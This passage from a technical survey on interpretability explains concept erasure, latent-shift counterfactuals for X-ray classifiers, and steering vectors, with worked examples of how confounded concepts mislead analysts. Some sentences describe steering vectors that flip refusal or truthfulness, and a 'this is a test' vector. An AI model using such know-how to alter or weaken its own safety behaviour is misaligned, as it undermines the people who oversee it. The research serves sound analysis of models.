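A simpler method, mean projection, removes the component along the line between the two group means. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that one such projection made gender about as hard for linear probes to detect as 35 rounds of INLP did, and changed the similarities between other words less. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that removing an activation's component along a steering vector, a common use of such vectors, is a special case of LEACE. The two methods are equivalent when the activations have mean zero,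 equal variances and no correlations with one another.

LEACE changes activations little enough that it can be applied at every layer in turn, a procedure called concept scrubbing. Scrubbing part of speech from LLaMA-7B raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random subspaces of the same rank left it at 0.69. SAL, an older erasure method that ignores correlations between activations, raised the loss to 3.24. A researcher who used only SAL would have greatly overestimated the importance of part of speech.

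LEACE may also damage more than the concept it targets. Using it to remove part-of-speech information from Pythia-6.9B raised the loss from 0.64 to 3.57, which is worse than the 2.66 a model would score using only token frequencies. A model that had lost only part of speech should still be able to use those frequencies, so the scrubbing probably disrupted other computations.

### Erasing service praise from the restaurant model

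The restaurant example shows why even the smallest edit can mislead. Let F and S now be +1 when a review praises the food or the service, respectively, and −1 otherwise. They agree in 82% of reviews, so their correlation is 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64. Suppose the model's activations are (F, S), its output margin is the first coordinate, and it gives a positive rating when the margin is positive. The model represents service praise but never uses it, so a perfect erasure of S would leave the margin unchanged.

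The analyst could set the second coordinate to zero. The activations become (F, 0) and the margin does not change, which is correct. But a probe can still predict S from F with 82% accuracy, so by the usual test she has failed to erase S.

If she uses INLP, the first probe predicts S from the second coordinate, and removing that coordinate leaves (F, 0). The next probe predicts S from F, so INLP removes F as well, which leaves every review with a margin of zero.

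If she uses LEACE, she subtracts (0.64S, S) from the activations, because the best linear prediction of S is S itself and its covariance with the activations is (0.64, 1). This leaves (F − 0.64S, 0). The variance of the first coordinate falls from 1 to 1 − 0.64² = 0.59, a loss of 41%.

| Edit | First coordinate afterwards | Margin if the review praises food and service | Margin if it praises only the food |
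|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the second coordinate | F | 1 | 1 |
| LEACE | F − 0.64S | 0.36 | 1.64 |
| Mean projection | 0.71F − 0.45S | 0.26 | 1.16 |
| INLP | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After LEACE, the size of the margin is only 0.36 wherever F and S agree. From this small margin, the analyst would wrongly conclude that the model had relied on service praise. The edit has also made the output depend on S, since two reviews that both praise the food now get different margins if only one praises the service. She would find a large effect if she measured margins but none if she counted changed ratings, because no rating changes sign.

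LEACE has not fully hidden S either. The edited coordinate is 0.36 or −1.64 when the review praises the service, and −0.36 or 1.64 when it does not. Each pair averages zero when weighted by frequency, so logistic regression cannot predict S from the coordinate. But the rule "positive means the service is praised" is still right for 82% of reviews, and a nonlinear probe can recover S exactly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the related point that a linear score's AUROC can exceed 0.5 even when the group means are equal.

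These problems arise because F itself predicts S, so no method can make S undecodable in this collection of reviews and also leave F intact. The analyst can avoid the conflict by fitting LEACE on reviews in which the two kinds of praise vary independently, because the covariance is then (0, 1) and LEACE removes only the second coordinate. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* also describes erasing a concept separately within each value of the task label. Here that would mean erasing S separately in reviews that praise the food and in those that don't, which also leaves F intact.

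Another method, SPLINCE, equalises the means while preserving the covariance between the activations and the task label. If the label is F, the margins in the example become 0.61 and 2.78. This restores the average relationship between food praise and the margin, but the margins for individual reviews are still wrong.

### Classifiers that never used the concept

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, found similar failures in trained networks. They also proved that even the first probe can rely on other features when the concept's own features are enough for 100% accuracy. A probe trained to separate two groups by the widest possible margin will give weight to a correlated feature if that feature moves the hardest cases further from the boundary. The probe's direction then tilts towards the correlated feature, so removing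 that direction removes some of the task's information and mixes the concept into the rest of the representation.

To test this, they needed classifiers that did not use the concept, so they trained each one on data in which the concept had only one value. One classifier judged whether two sentences contradict each other, and the concept was the presence of negation words. Two others classified tweets, with the author's gender or race as the concept. A good eraser should have left all three unchanged. But when the concept and the task were correlated in the data used for erasure, INLP eventually reduced the contradiction classifier to chance accuracy and the tweet classifiers to below 60%.

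Stopping early can also leave the classifier more sensitive to the concept than it was before erasure. In a synthetic task, the classifier had to detect number words, and the concept being erased was sentence length. In data where the two labels agreed on 80% of examples, the classifier's accuracy began to fall at the seventh round of erasure. By then, changing a sentence's length moved the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the erasure.

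Amnesic probing would therefore indicate that these classifiers used concepts they did not use. The random-direction control is unlikely to prevent this, because the tilted probe overlaps with the task's features far more than random directions do.

### Protecting a named confounder

CausaLM addresses this problem by explicitly preserving information about the confounder. Feder and colleagues train a second copy of a language model such as BERT on two additional tasks. In the first, they train a small classifier to predict the concept of interest from the copy's representation, and train the copy to make that classifier fail. In the second, they train the copy to keep representing a control concept. For the news classifier, this training might remove information about the adjectives but preserve information about which politician the article discusses.

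They then compare a classifier's output probabilities under the two representations:

effect = Σ_k | E[p_k(original)] − E[p_k(counterfactual)] |,

where p_k is the probability of class k and the averages are over texts. If the average probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 with the original representation and 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 with the other, the effect is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6. The measure can miss effects that raise a probability for some texts and lower it for others, because they cancel in the average.

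Feder and colleagues argue that INLP tends to overestimate effects because it has no control concepts. In the restaurant example, CausaLM would ideally remove S and keep F. But it protects only the confounders that researchers name, and adversarial training may not fully erase the concept. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, a related method left classifiers relying on the unwanted concept, and even made a classifier that had not used the concept start using it. CausaLM also changes the representation before the classifier learns its task, so part of the measured difference may come from the extra training.

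### Completeness and selectivity

An erasure is complete if the concept is gone and selective if nothing else has changed. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) defined a score for each in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*. They used BERT and sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where the model has to choose between "locks" and "lock". The target property is the number (singular or plural) of the subject ("boy"), and the erasure should leave the number of the noun just before the gap ("keys") unchanged.

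To judge the edits, they trained separate validation probes on sentences in which the subject's grammatical number was independent of the other noun's. These probes identified the subject's number with 99.4% accuracy and the other noun's with 88.4%. The probes that guided the edits were trained on different sentences, which kept the natural correlation between the two.

Let δ be the total variation distance between two probability distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. For a property with two values,

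completeness of a removal = 1 − 2δ(probe's output after the edit, 50–50),

selectivity = 1 − δ(output for the other property after the edit, output before it) / m,

where m is the largest change possible. Some methods switch the property to its other value instead of removing it. For these, completeness is 1 − δ, and the target is full confidence in the new value. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so an edit that does nothing scores zero despite being perfectly selective.

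The table shows each method at its most reliable setting in BERT's final layer.

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Switches the value, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Switches the value, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Switches the value, nonlinear | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Switches the value, nonlinear | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
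| INLP | Removes the property, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removes the property, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep uses the same probes as INLP but moves each activation across their decision boundaries. No method was reliable in every layer. AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12, while the nonlinear methods did best in layers 1 to 9.

Canby and colleagues conclude that switching a property works better than removing it. They suggest that the idea of removal is flawed, because the subject of an English sentence is always singular or plural. However, the scoring may exaggerate the gap. A method that switches the value can reach full completeness with a large enough edit, but a removal reaches it only if the validation probe gives singular and plural equal probability. If an edit made the probe give every sentence a 90% probability of being singular, it would have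 removed all information about number, yet its completeness would be only 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2. The score therefore measures how a probe trained before the edit responds, not how much information is left. That is still relevant to a causal test, because the model's later layers were also trained before the edit.

*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same scores to a larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and to the small Pythia-70M. All the established methods in its main comparison switch a concept's value instead of removing the concept, so the paper does not show whether removal works better in newer models.

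### Interpreting null and positive results

If erasure does not change the output, the researcher can conclude that the layers after the edit did not depend on the removed information, at least for these inputs and this measure of the output. This conclusion is stronger if the eraser removed more than the target concept. For example, if an edit removes both kinds of praise and the margin still does not change, service praise is unlikely to matter. But if the eraser left part of the concept, or left it in a nonlinear form, the model may still be using it.

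A null result at one layer is also weak evidence about the rest of the network. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT processes phrase boundaries before the last layer. In their tests with hidden words, erasing the boundaries did the most damage in layers 5 to 7, although the loss for phrase starts was small. Later layers can also rebuild what an eraser removes. With the words visible, erasing coarse part of speech from any one of the first seven layers lowered the accuracy of probes on later layers by only 6 to 13 points.

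If the output changes, it depends on something the researcher removed or disturbed. That may be the concept, a correlate of it, or the general condition of the activations. Removing random directions for comparison and checking the output help rule out general damage. When Tiwari and colleagues removed features from Gemma's activations, they checked that the model still answered only "True" or "False". The features shared by their two rankings made up just 5.7% of the activation vector's length on average.

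To check that the output didn't change because the eraser removed a correlated concept, a researcher can fit the eraser on data in which the two concepts vary independently. She can also follow Kumar and colleagues' advice and try the eraser on a model trained not to use the concept. If that model's output changes too, the change in the original model's output is not evidence that the original model used the concept.

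The kinds of errors a model makes after erasure can help identify what the eraser removed. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part of speech with the words hidden, BERT's accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82% to 17%, but its accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. Random removal left accuracy on determiners at 84%. In 12,700 places that called for a determiner, a conjunction or punctuation, BERT predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the erasure and 3,982 times afterwards. We would expect these errors if the model had lost information about parts of speech, and general damage would not readily explain them.

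## Shifting a latent representation along a concept direction

Erasing a concept shows how a network behaves without it. A researcher can also push a representation towards a concept by adding a vector and then running the rest of the computation. This operation, called a latent shift, has two common uses. Some researchers shift the code inside an image generator to produce an altered image, then run a classifier on that image. Others shift the activations of the model they are studying and call the added vector a steering vector. In both cases, the shift can change other concepts besides the intended one.

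### Altered X-rays from a generator's code

An autoencoder is a pair of networks. The encoder E compresses an image x into a code z, and the decoder D turns the code back into an image. Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, trained one on chest X-rays, separately from the classifiers they wanted to explain. If f is a classifier's score for a disease, their method (Latent Shift) computes

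z_λ = z + λ ∂f(D(z))/∂z and x′_λ = D(z_λ).

The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the code raises the score fastest. A positive λ exaggerates the features that raise the score, and a negative λ removes them. The researchers chose a range of λ that took the prediction from a 30% fall to a 5% rise, and joined the resulting images into a short looping video.

Following the gradient of the pixels instead would produce an adversarial attack, in which scattered changes too faint to see still alter the score. The decoder prevents most of this because it has learned to generate chest X-rays. The evidence is in what changes in the picture, and a person has to look at it and name the concept. The change in score is not evidence, because the method picks the direction that produces it.

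What the person sees also depends on the size of the autoencoder's code. With a large code, the changes were spotty and did not clearly alter the disease. With a smaller one, the heart visibly grew and shrank, but if the code was too small, the ribs disappeared. Cohen and colleagues chose a code of 4,608 numbers, a size they tuned to the diseases they were studying.

Passing an image through the autoencoder without any shift also lowered the classifiers' predictions, by an average of 0.12 for images with the disease and 0.04 for those without. One classifier's average prediction for effusion (fluid around the lungs) fell from 0.54 to 0.32 on positive images. A shifted image should be compared with the unshifted reconstruction, because comparing it with the original would count this drop as an effect of the shift.

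### Could radiologists spot the false positives?

Cohen and colleagues asked two radiologists to assess 240 positive predictions by one classifier, half of which were wrong. The radiologists saw each prediction twice, once with three standard heat maps of the pixels that mattered most and once with the Latent Shift video and a heat map made from it. Each time, they rated their confidence in the prediction from 1 to 5.

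A useful explanation would raise confidence in correct predictions and lower it in false ones. The videos raised confidence in correct predictions by 0.15 points (p = 0.01), which is small compared with the standard deviation of 0.95. Confidence in false positives also rose, by 0.04 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.57). Cohen and colleagues took this as a warning about overconfidence, but noted that some of the "false" positives may have been mislabelled.

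*The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023), a short report on the same study, gives results for each condition. The videos helped most with masses, where confidence rose by 0.25 for correct predictions and fell by 0.15 for false ones. In some false positives, the classifier had mistaken an implanted port for a mass, and the error became clear when the port shrank in the video. But masses were the best of six conditions, and each condition had only 20 correct and 20 false predictions, so the result needs repeating.

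The radiologists also had doubts about pneumothorax, which is air between the lung and the chest wall. One was sure the classifier sometimes predicted it just because the patient had a chest tube. Doctors insert the tube to treat the condition, so a classifier that relies on the tube will be poor at finding untreated cases. The heat maps fit this suspicion, since they hardly overlapped with the areas experts had marked. Cohen and colleagues think the images were too coarse to show the edge of the lung. Testing the suspicion would require removing the tube from the images while leaving the lungs unchanged.

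### When the generator is the confounder

A decoder trained on real X-rays learns which features occur together. If tubes and collapsed lungs usually appear in the same images, a single shift in the latent representation may make the decoder draw both, even if the classifier responds only to the tube. A viewer who sees the lung change might then wrongly conclude that the classifier responds to the lung too.

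Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object that such methods explain one black box with another, and propose an alternative that uses no generator. To find out what would change a classifier's output for a brain scan from "no tumour" to "tumour", they look up the most similar scan that it classifies as showing a tumour and find a minimal set of pixels sufficient for that result. They then shift the pixel values in a small patch of the first scan towards those values until the classification changes.

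This removes the generator's influence, but also the constraint that kept the images realistic, so the patch may not resemble anything found in a patient. Kelly and colleagues accept this because they want to audit the classifier, and even a meaningless patch is worth knowing about if it flips a diagnosis. Such a patch is less useful for deciding which medical concept drives the classifier's output on ordinary scans.

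*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) also uses a generator, but lets the researcher choose the concept in advance. Its model, RadCF, takes an X-ray and four recorded attributes: age, sex, whether there is an effusion, and the view (whether the beam passed through the patient from front to back or from back to front). RadCF encodes the image and works back to a noise vector that should hold everything the attributes do not determine. The researcher then changes one attribute, and RadCF generates a new image from the same noise. This procedure follows Pearl's three steps for a counterfactual and does not use the classifier under test.

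Xing and colleagues used separate classifiers to check whether each edit had changed the intended attribute and left the others unchanged. The table shows the results of using three other image editors to try to change the effusion status of 1,000 X-rays.

| Editor | Effusion status as intended | View unchanged | Sex unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL, a general model, with a text prompt | 77.6% | 74.8% | 68.0% |
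| RadEdit, an X-ray editor, with the area marked by hand | 56.6% | 99.5% | 97.2% |
| RadEdit, adapted to take recorded attributes | 68.2% | 100.0% | 97.6% |

Some of these failures may be errors by the classifiers used to judge the edits. Even so, an analyst who used the first editor to measure the effect of effusion would also change the apparent sex of many patients. The other two editors mostly avoid this but often fail to change the effusion, so a classifier that relies on effusion could appear not to rely on it.

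#### Exposing a shortcut

Patients too ill to stand often have their X-ray taken lying down, from front to back, so a classifier may learn to use the view as a sign of disease. Xing and colleagues trained ten classifiers to detect effusion, each on data with a different correlation between view and effusion. When they changed only the view, the share of predictions that changed rose from 11% with no correlation in the training data to 47% with the strongest. All ten classifiers had an AUROC between 0.72 and 0.84 on real images, so ordinary testing would not have revealed this reliance on the view.

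The 11% may not reflect any reliance on the view. In a separate test of RadCF, a judging classifier recovered the original effusion status from only 72.6% of images after a change of view, so some edits may have altered the effusion too. The increase from 11% to 47% is better evidence of reliance than either figure alone, because generator errors should affect all ten classifiers similarly.

When images edited to change the view were added to the training data, 11.5% of predictions changed under the strongest correlation, compared with 59.3% without those images in the same experiment. This is encouraging, but a classifier trained on a generator's edits may learn to ignore only those edits. Real X-rays of the same patients from both views would be a harder test.

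RadCF also assumes that there are no unobserved confounders. Suppose the severity of a patient's illness affects both the view and the number of tubes in the image, and nobody has recorded severity or tubes. The generator will learn that front-to-back images tend to contain tubes, and may add some when it changes the view. The classifier's response to the tubes would then be mistaken for a response to the view. Xing and colleagues say that real data probably violate the assumption and that observational data alone cannot test it. They argue that the images can still be useful. The shortcut experiment supports this, because the researchers had created the bias themselves.

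Recording more attributes can reduce the problem. On a Brazilian data set with labels for tubes and other devices, Xing and colleagues added devices as a fifth attribute, and 72.9% of the edits succeeded. Such edits could test whether a pneumothorax classifier relies on the chest tube if they succeeded more often.

### Steering a model's own activations

To steer a language model, a researcher adds a vector to the activations at some layer while the model runs:

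h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength. The usual choice for v is the difference of means:

v = E[h | C = 1] − E[h | C = 0].

TCAV measures how fast the output changes along a direction, whereas steering takes an actual step.

With α = 1, the shift moves the average of the group without the concept exactly onto the average of the group with it. Everything that differs on average between the groups therefore changes, whether or not it has anything to do with C. If the activations are a sum of concepts c_j, each along its own direction a_j, then

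v = Σ_j (E[c_j | C = 1] − E[c_j | C = 0]) a_j.

The vector contains every correlated concept, in proportion to how much that concept differs between the two groups.

### Steering the restaurant model

Suppose the restaurant model from earlier codes F and S as +1 or −1, has activations (F, S), and gives an output that depends only on the sign of the first coordinate.

The analyst wants a steering vector for service praise. Among reviews that praise the service, 82% also praise the food, so the average of F is 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64. Among the others it is −0.64. The average of S is 1 in one group and −1 in the other. The difference of means is

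v = (0.64 − (−0.64), 1 − (−1)) = (1.28, 2).

When she adds v, the first coordinate of every negative review rises from −1 to 0.28, and its output becomes positive. Any strength above 1/1.28 ≈ 0.78 is enough to flip the output.

She could avoid this by choosing reviews in which food praise is equally common in both groups. The average of F is then the same in both, so v is (0, 2), and adding it changes no output. In the town where bad restaurants train their waiters well, only 18% of the reviews that praise the service also praise the food. If she used those reviews, v would be (−1.28, 2), and adding it would make every output negative.

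| Reviews used to build the vector | v | First coordinate of a negative review after the shift | First coordinate of a positive review after the shift | Share of outputs positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As found | (1.28, 2) | 0.28 | 2.28 | 100% |
| Food praise balanced | (0, 2) | −1 | 1 | 50% |
| From the other town | (−1.28, 2) | −2.28 | −0.28 | 0% |

Depending on which vector they add, the analyst could report that service praise makes the same model's output positive, has no effect on it, or makes it negative. Each experiment intervenes on the model and correctly measures the effect of adding its vector, but the analyst is wrong to call the first and third vectors "service praise".

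A probe might have done better here. A logistic regression with almost no penalty on its weights would find a direction close to (0, 1), because S has its own coordinate. But if the activations held only F, both methods would return the direction for food praise.

### Vectors that capture the answer label

Confounding is hard to avoid when the contrast is between a model's successes and its failures. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) asked a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. For example, "Bob is a friend of Alice" follows from "Alice is a friend of Bob", and "Alice is married to Alice" contradicts "Alice is married to Bob". The model almost always answered "entailment", so it was right on nearly every item where the statement followed and wrong on all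 4,957 contradictions.

The researchers built a steering vector at layer 13 of 16 from the difference between items the model got right and items it got wrong. When they added it only on contradiction items, accuracy on those items rose from 0% to 100%. A vector that makes the model answer "contradiction" to everything would score just as well, so this result doesn't show that the vector repaired the model's reasoning.

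To tell the two apart, Yuan and Vlachos used a test they call cross-rule transfer. They added the vector while the model answered 500 items of the kind it already handled. A repair should have left these answers unchanged, but accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, and the model wrongly answered "contradiction" on 298 items. In a similar experiment on more natural sentences, a vector built from failures on those sentences cut accuracy from at least 95% to 35.4%.

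Other controls support the same conclusion. Adding the vector only at the final answer token corrected all the contradiction items, but adding it only during the preceding written reasoning corrected none. Random vectors of the same length changed nothing. On three other reasoning benchmarks, adding a constant to the answer word's score, without changing the activations, gave the same accuracy as steering. This match is weak evidence, since any two methods that force the same answer will have the same accuracy.

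By definition, the vector should point towards entailment, so it is unclear why adding it produced contradictions. The results for weaker shifts also conflict. According to the text, no strength corrected the contradictions without harming the other items, but a table lists 100% accuracy on the source benchmark for strengths from 0.25 to 1.0. The test gives good reason to reject the claim of a repair at the chosen strength of 1.5, but not yet at every strength.

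Shifting a model's answers towards one label can also improve accuracy. Qwen-3.5-9B-Instruct wrongly answered "contradiction" to 270 of the 500 items. Its own steering vector pushed answers towards "entailment", cutting these errors to 129 and raising accuracy from 45.2% to 74.2%. Someone who didn't check which answers changed could mistake this for better reasoning.

### Directions that detect a concept but suppress it

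Steering usually relies on the assumption that if activations with a concept lie further along v, then adding v will promote the concept. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found many exceptions. They tested five concepts, including refusal, truthfulness and wealth-seeking, on individual attention heads in Olmo 3 7B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B. For each head that could separate examples with the concept well from those without it, they added the difference between the two groups' mean activations at more than 40 strengths, discarding strengths that degraded the output.

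For each of the 15 combinations of model and concept, the researchers selected three vectors that worked as expected and three that worked in reverse. In Qwen, one vector detected wealth-seeking answers with an AUROC of 0.97, but adding more of it made the model favor such answers less. The problem occurred in all 15 combinations, but the 45 inverted vectors can't be used to estimate how common it is, because the researchers searched for them deliberately.

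This can happen when a component dampens a signal. Suppose an early activation H is +1 for harmful requests and −1 for others, a later activation R copies it, and the model refuses when 2H − R is positive. Since R equals H, 2H − R also equals H, so R predicts refusal perfectly. But for harmful requests, adding 2 to R changes 2H − R from 1 to −1, so the model complies. H is a confounder because it drives refusal and also activates R, which reduces refusal. Torop and colleagues do not establish whether their inverted vectors arise this way.

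They offer a way to detect inverted vectors without generating text. They shift one head towards the concept, then check whether later heads move towards or away from their own directions for that concept. The average movement distinguished inverted from ordinary vectors with an AUROC of 0.91.

A common steering method shifts the heads that best detect a concept, all with the same sign. Torop and colleagues reversed the sign wherever their check suggested inversion, which improved the results in 27 of 30 experiments. Detection accuracy had worked well for choosing which heads to shift but poorly for choosing the direction. For example, Gemma's truthfulness score was 0.71 without steering. With the same sign for every head, steering towards truthfulness left the score at 0.71, and steering away from it raised the score to 0.75. With the corrected signs, steering towards truthfulness raised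 the score to 0.82, and steering away lowered it to 0.65.

### When the effect depends on which answer was already likelier

Models tend to give more probability to correct answers than to wrong ones, so a vector built from correct and wrong answers may represent probability instead of correctness. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that many directions labelled "correct", "safe" or "unbiased" represent probability instead of the labelled concept. They call the set of continuations that give the same answer an answer basin, and the total probability of those continuations the basin's mass, m(a).

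To separate the two explanations, they trained probes on pairs of correct and wrong answers, always labelled correctly. In one condition the correct answer always had more probability mass, and in the other the wrong answer did. They then tested both sets of probes on the same new questions, against a baseline that used the answers' average log-probability. In all twelve combinations of four models and three data sets, probes from the first condition chose correct answers more often than the baseline, and probes from the second chose them less often.

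In another test, the probes were trained only on wrong answers, learning to predict which of two had more mass. They still beat the baseline at choosing correct answers on two data sets.

For steering, the hypothesis predicts that adding the vector will favor whichever answer was likelier beforehand. Let G(a) be the logarithm of an answer's mass after the shift divided by its mass before. Then for any two answers a and b,

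log(m(a)/m(b)) × (G(a) − G(b)) > 0.

On questions about safety and social bias, a vector built to favor correct answers in Gemma-3-4B-PT favored whichever answer already had more probability mass, even when that answer was wrong.

Suppose shifting a representation along a vector multiplies the log-odds between two answers by 1.5. A probability of 60% then rises to about 65%, and one of 40% falls to about 35%. If the correct answer starts at 60% in four fifths of the questions and at 40% in the rest, its average probability rises by about 3 percentage points. A researcher could mistakenly conclude that the vector made the model more truthful, when it only made the model more confident.

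The steering result comes from a single small model, and the probing results come from questions with a fixed list of answers. These results are too limited to support the paper's subtitle, "We Are Not Probing or Steering Concepts", but they are a good reason to report the effect of steering separately for questions the model would have got right and wrong without steering.

### What determines the size of an effect

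A shift may also have little effect even when the direction is right. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, break the effect of a small shift into three factors. Let p be the model's probabilities for the next token. Let r be 1 for tokens that express the concept, such as "cannot" for refusal, and 0 for the rest. Let Jv be the change in each token's score when one adds v, to a first approximation. The change in the total probability of the concept's tokens is then approximately the covariance of r and Jv under p, which equals

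σ(Jv) × σ(r) × Corr(r, Jv),

where σ is the standard deviation.

The first factor, capacity, is large if the shift changes the tokens' scores by different amounts, whether or not those tokens belong to the concept. Adding the same amount to every score would leave the probabilities unchanged. The second, responsiveness, equals √(q(1 − q)), where q is the total probability of the concept's tokens before the shift. It is 0.5 when q is 50% but only about 0.1 when q is 1%. The third, alignment, is positive if the shift raises the scores of the concept's tokens relative to the others and negative if it lowers them.

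Shafran and Geva measured these factors for 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Low capacity cut the effect by 84% and low responsiveness cut it by 95%. Low alignment could reverse the effect, and the best direction for promoting a concept varied considerably between contexts. While the text remained fluent, about 94.5% of the gains in token probability went to tokens already in the top 2.5%.

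A null result from steering is hard to interpret. If adding a "this is a test" vector does not change the refusal rate on prompts the model almost never refuses, the concept may still affect refusal, but too weakly to show on those prompts. Researchers should include prompts on which the model sometimes refuses and sometimes complies.

A large effect also doesn't show that the vector represents the concept it is named after. The confounded restaurant vector (1.28, 2) changes the output because part of it points along F, and a vector containing only service praise would have no capacity. Shafran and Geva found that differences of means had 90% more capacity than random directions, compared with 38% more for linear probes. Correlated concepts that the model uses could account for part of this advantage, though the comparison was not designed to test that.

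They also trained probes restricted to the directions with high capacity. These steered 17% to 118% better, depending on the model, and were only 3% less accurate at detecting the concept. The restriction is useful for controlling a model but risky for explaining one, because choosing directions that move the output makes any direction found more likely to seem important.

### Building and testing a better vector

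#### Balanced contrast sets

The best protection is to build the vector from examples in which the suspected confounder is equally common with and without the concept. If the examples already exist, the analyst can compute a separate difference for each value of the confounder and average them:

v = Σ_f P(F = f) (E[h | S = 1, F = f] − E[h | S = −1, F = f]).

This is the adjustment formula applied to activations. In the restaurant example both differences are (0, 2), so the average is too.

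The formula requires examples of every combination of answer label and success or failure. Yuan and Vlachos suggest balancing successes and failures within each label, but they did not test this. They could not have done it with their main model, because it never got a contradiction right and so there were no successes to balance against the failures. A researcher would first need prompts that the model sometimes gets right.

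Another option is to subtract the vector's component along the confounder's direction, if that direction is known. This turns (1.28, 2) into (0, 2) as well. If the directions for the two concepts overlap, the subtraction also removes part of the intended concept. Both methods deal only with confounders that somebody has thought of.

#### Matched random vectors

Comparing the steering vector with random vectors of the same length rules out general disruption but not confounding. The confounded vector (1.28, 2), which has a length of 2.37, would easily pass this test. If the restaurant model had 4,096 activations, a random vector of that length would typically change the food coordinate by about 2.37/√4096 = 0.04, far less than the 1 needed to flip an output.

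Random vectors are also a weak control because few directions have much effect on the output. By Shafran and Geva's measure, a typical model's sensitivity was concentrated in the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions, about 1% of the total. A stricter control is a vector for an unrelated concept, built the same way from the same kind of text.

#### Transfer tests

A transfer test applies the vector to inputs on which the intended concept and its rival predict different results. Cross-rule transfer does this for answer labels. For answer probability, the equivalent test applies the vector to questions where the wrong answer is more likely than the right one.

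Failing such a test is more informative than passing it. Yuan and Vlachos count a vector as a general repair if accuracy on the other items stays at 95% or above, but a vector that had no effect on those items would also pass. The inputs therefore need to include some on which the intended concept should change the answer.

### Learning concept directions from pairs of texts

All these remedies require someone to name the confounder, whereas sparse shift autoencoders are meant to separate concepts without labels. In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026) start from pairs of texts that differ in several unknown concepts but not in all. For instance, two descriptions of spectacles might differ in color, texture and how attractive the spectacles sound, but both describe a round frame.

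For each pair, the method subtracts one activation vector from the other to get a difference δ. An encoder turns δ into a short list of concept changes, and a decoder rebuilds δ as a weighted sum of learned directions. Training minimises the reconstruction error while limiting the average size of the listed changes, which encourages the autoencoder to use as few concepts as possible for each pair. The decoder's directions then serve as steering vectors.

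Joshi and colleagues prove that the method recovers the true directions, apart from their order and scale, under four assumptions:

- The activations are a linear function of the concepts.
- None of the directions for concepts that vary within pairs is a combination of the others. There can therefore be no more such concepts than activations.
- The changes in the data are varied enough to span every combination of these concepts.
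- For each concept, the pairs in which it stays fixed include, between them, changes in every other concept. The sizes of the changes also vary continuously.

The fourth assumption separates the concepts. Suppose food praise has direction a_F and service praise has direction a_S, and every pair changes both by varying amounts s and t, so that δ = s·a_F + t·a_S. The true directions explain each pair with two changes, but so do a_F + a_S and a_F − a_S, with changes of (s + t)/2 and (s − t)/2. Both solutions fit perfectly and are equally sparse, so the data cannot distinguish them. The problem is worse if the two concepts always change by the same amount, because the single merged direction a_F + a_S then explains every pair with one change instead of two.

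If we add some pairs that change only the food remarks and others that change only the service remarks, each new pair can be described by a shift along one true direction but needs shifts along both mixed directions, so sparsity now favors the true directions.

When there are more than two concepts, no pair has to change just one. With food, service and noise, it is enough that some pairs change food and service, some change service and noise, and some change food and noise. Each concept then stays fixed in some pairs while the other two change. The concepts can also be correlated, as long as they sometimes change separately.

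The proof limits the average number of concepts that change to its true value, which nobody knows for real text. In practice, the researchers limit the total size of the changes instead, because the number is hard to optimise directly. The analysis also concerns activations after the last layer, whereas most steering takes place earlier. The theorem identifies directions but does not show that the model uses them. In the restaurant model, a perfect sparse shift autoencoder would return separate directions for food and service, but the analyst would still have to add each one to the representation to learn that only food praise affects the output.

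Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, use a similar autoencoder to split an existing steering vector. They computed the vector from the difference between unsafe and safe answers, paired each unsafe activation with the most similar safe one, and trained a small sparse autoencoder on the differences. Some of the resulting directions related to rejecting requests. Removing these from the original vector changed the model's behaviour, so the "unsafe" vector had contained more than one influence on the output.

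Hiramatsu and colleagues say they use "disentanglement" in a looser sense, and their pairs need not meet the theorem's conditions. A language model named each direction by comparing steered with unsteered answers, so the names describe how adding a direction changes the text. This may differ from what the direction represents when the model runs without steering.

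## Measuring how much of an effect passes through a mediator

Steering and erasure can show that the output depends on some part of a network, but not how much of an input's effect passes through that part. In the earlier example of violent vocabulary and refusal, the direct effect was the same whether the mediating activation pattern was on or off. In a trained network, the direct effect may differ between the two cases, and then there can be two different values for the share of the input's effect that passes through the mediator.

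### Direct and indirect effects

Let X be a property of the input that is 0 or 1, M a mediator and Y the output. Write Y(x, M(x′)) for the output on input x when M takes the value it would have on input x′. If x and x′ are equal, this is an ordinary run. For a change from X = 0 to X = 1, Pearl's definitions from 2001 are:

- total effect = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))
- natural direct effect = Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))
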